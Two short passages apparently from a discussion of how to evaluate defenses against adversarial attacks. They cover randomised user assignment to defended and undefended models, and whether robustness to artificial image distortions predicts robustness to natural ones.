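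Attackers keep the inputs that work on the defended model they face, so replaying recorded attacks on an undefended copy would not give a fair comparison. Li and Zhao's selected prompts had a similar bias.

A fairer method would be to randomly assign users or accounts to a defended or an undefended model, then count confirmed attacks on each. Attackers could adapt to the model they faced, and the groups would otherwise be alike. But confirmed attacks may be too rare for a clear result, attackers with several accounts could seek out the weaker model, and a company may not want to leave some users without a defense it believes in.

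Broader laboratory tests can partly substitute for tests on naturally different images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a finding by Taori and colleagues that resistance to artificial distortions only weakly predicts performance on such images. It also cites a later finding by Laugros and colleagues that the link is much stronger when the tests cover a wide range of distortions. Both findings concern images that nobody altered to fool a model, so they may not carry over to attackers who search for changes the tests left out.
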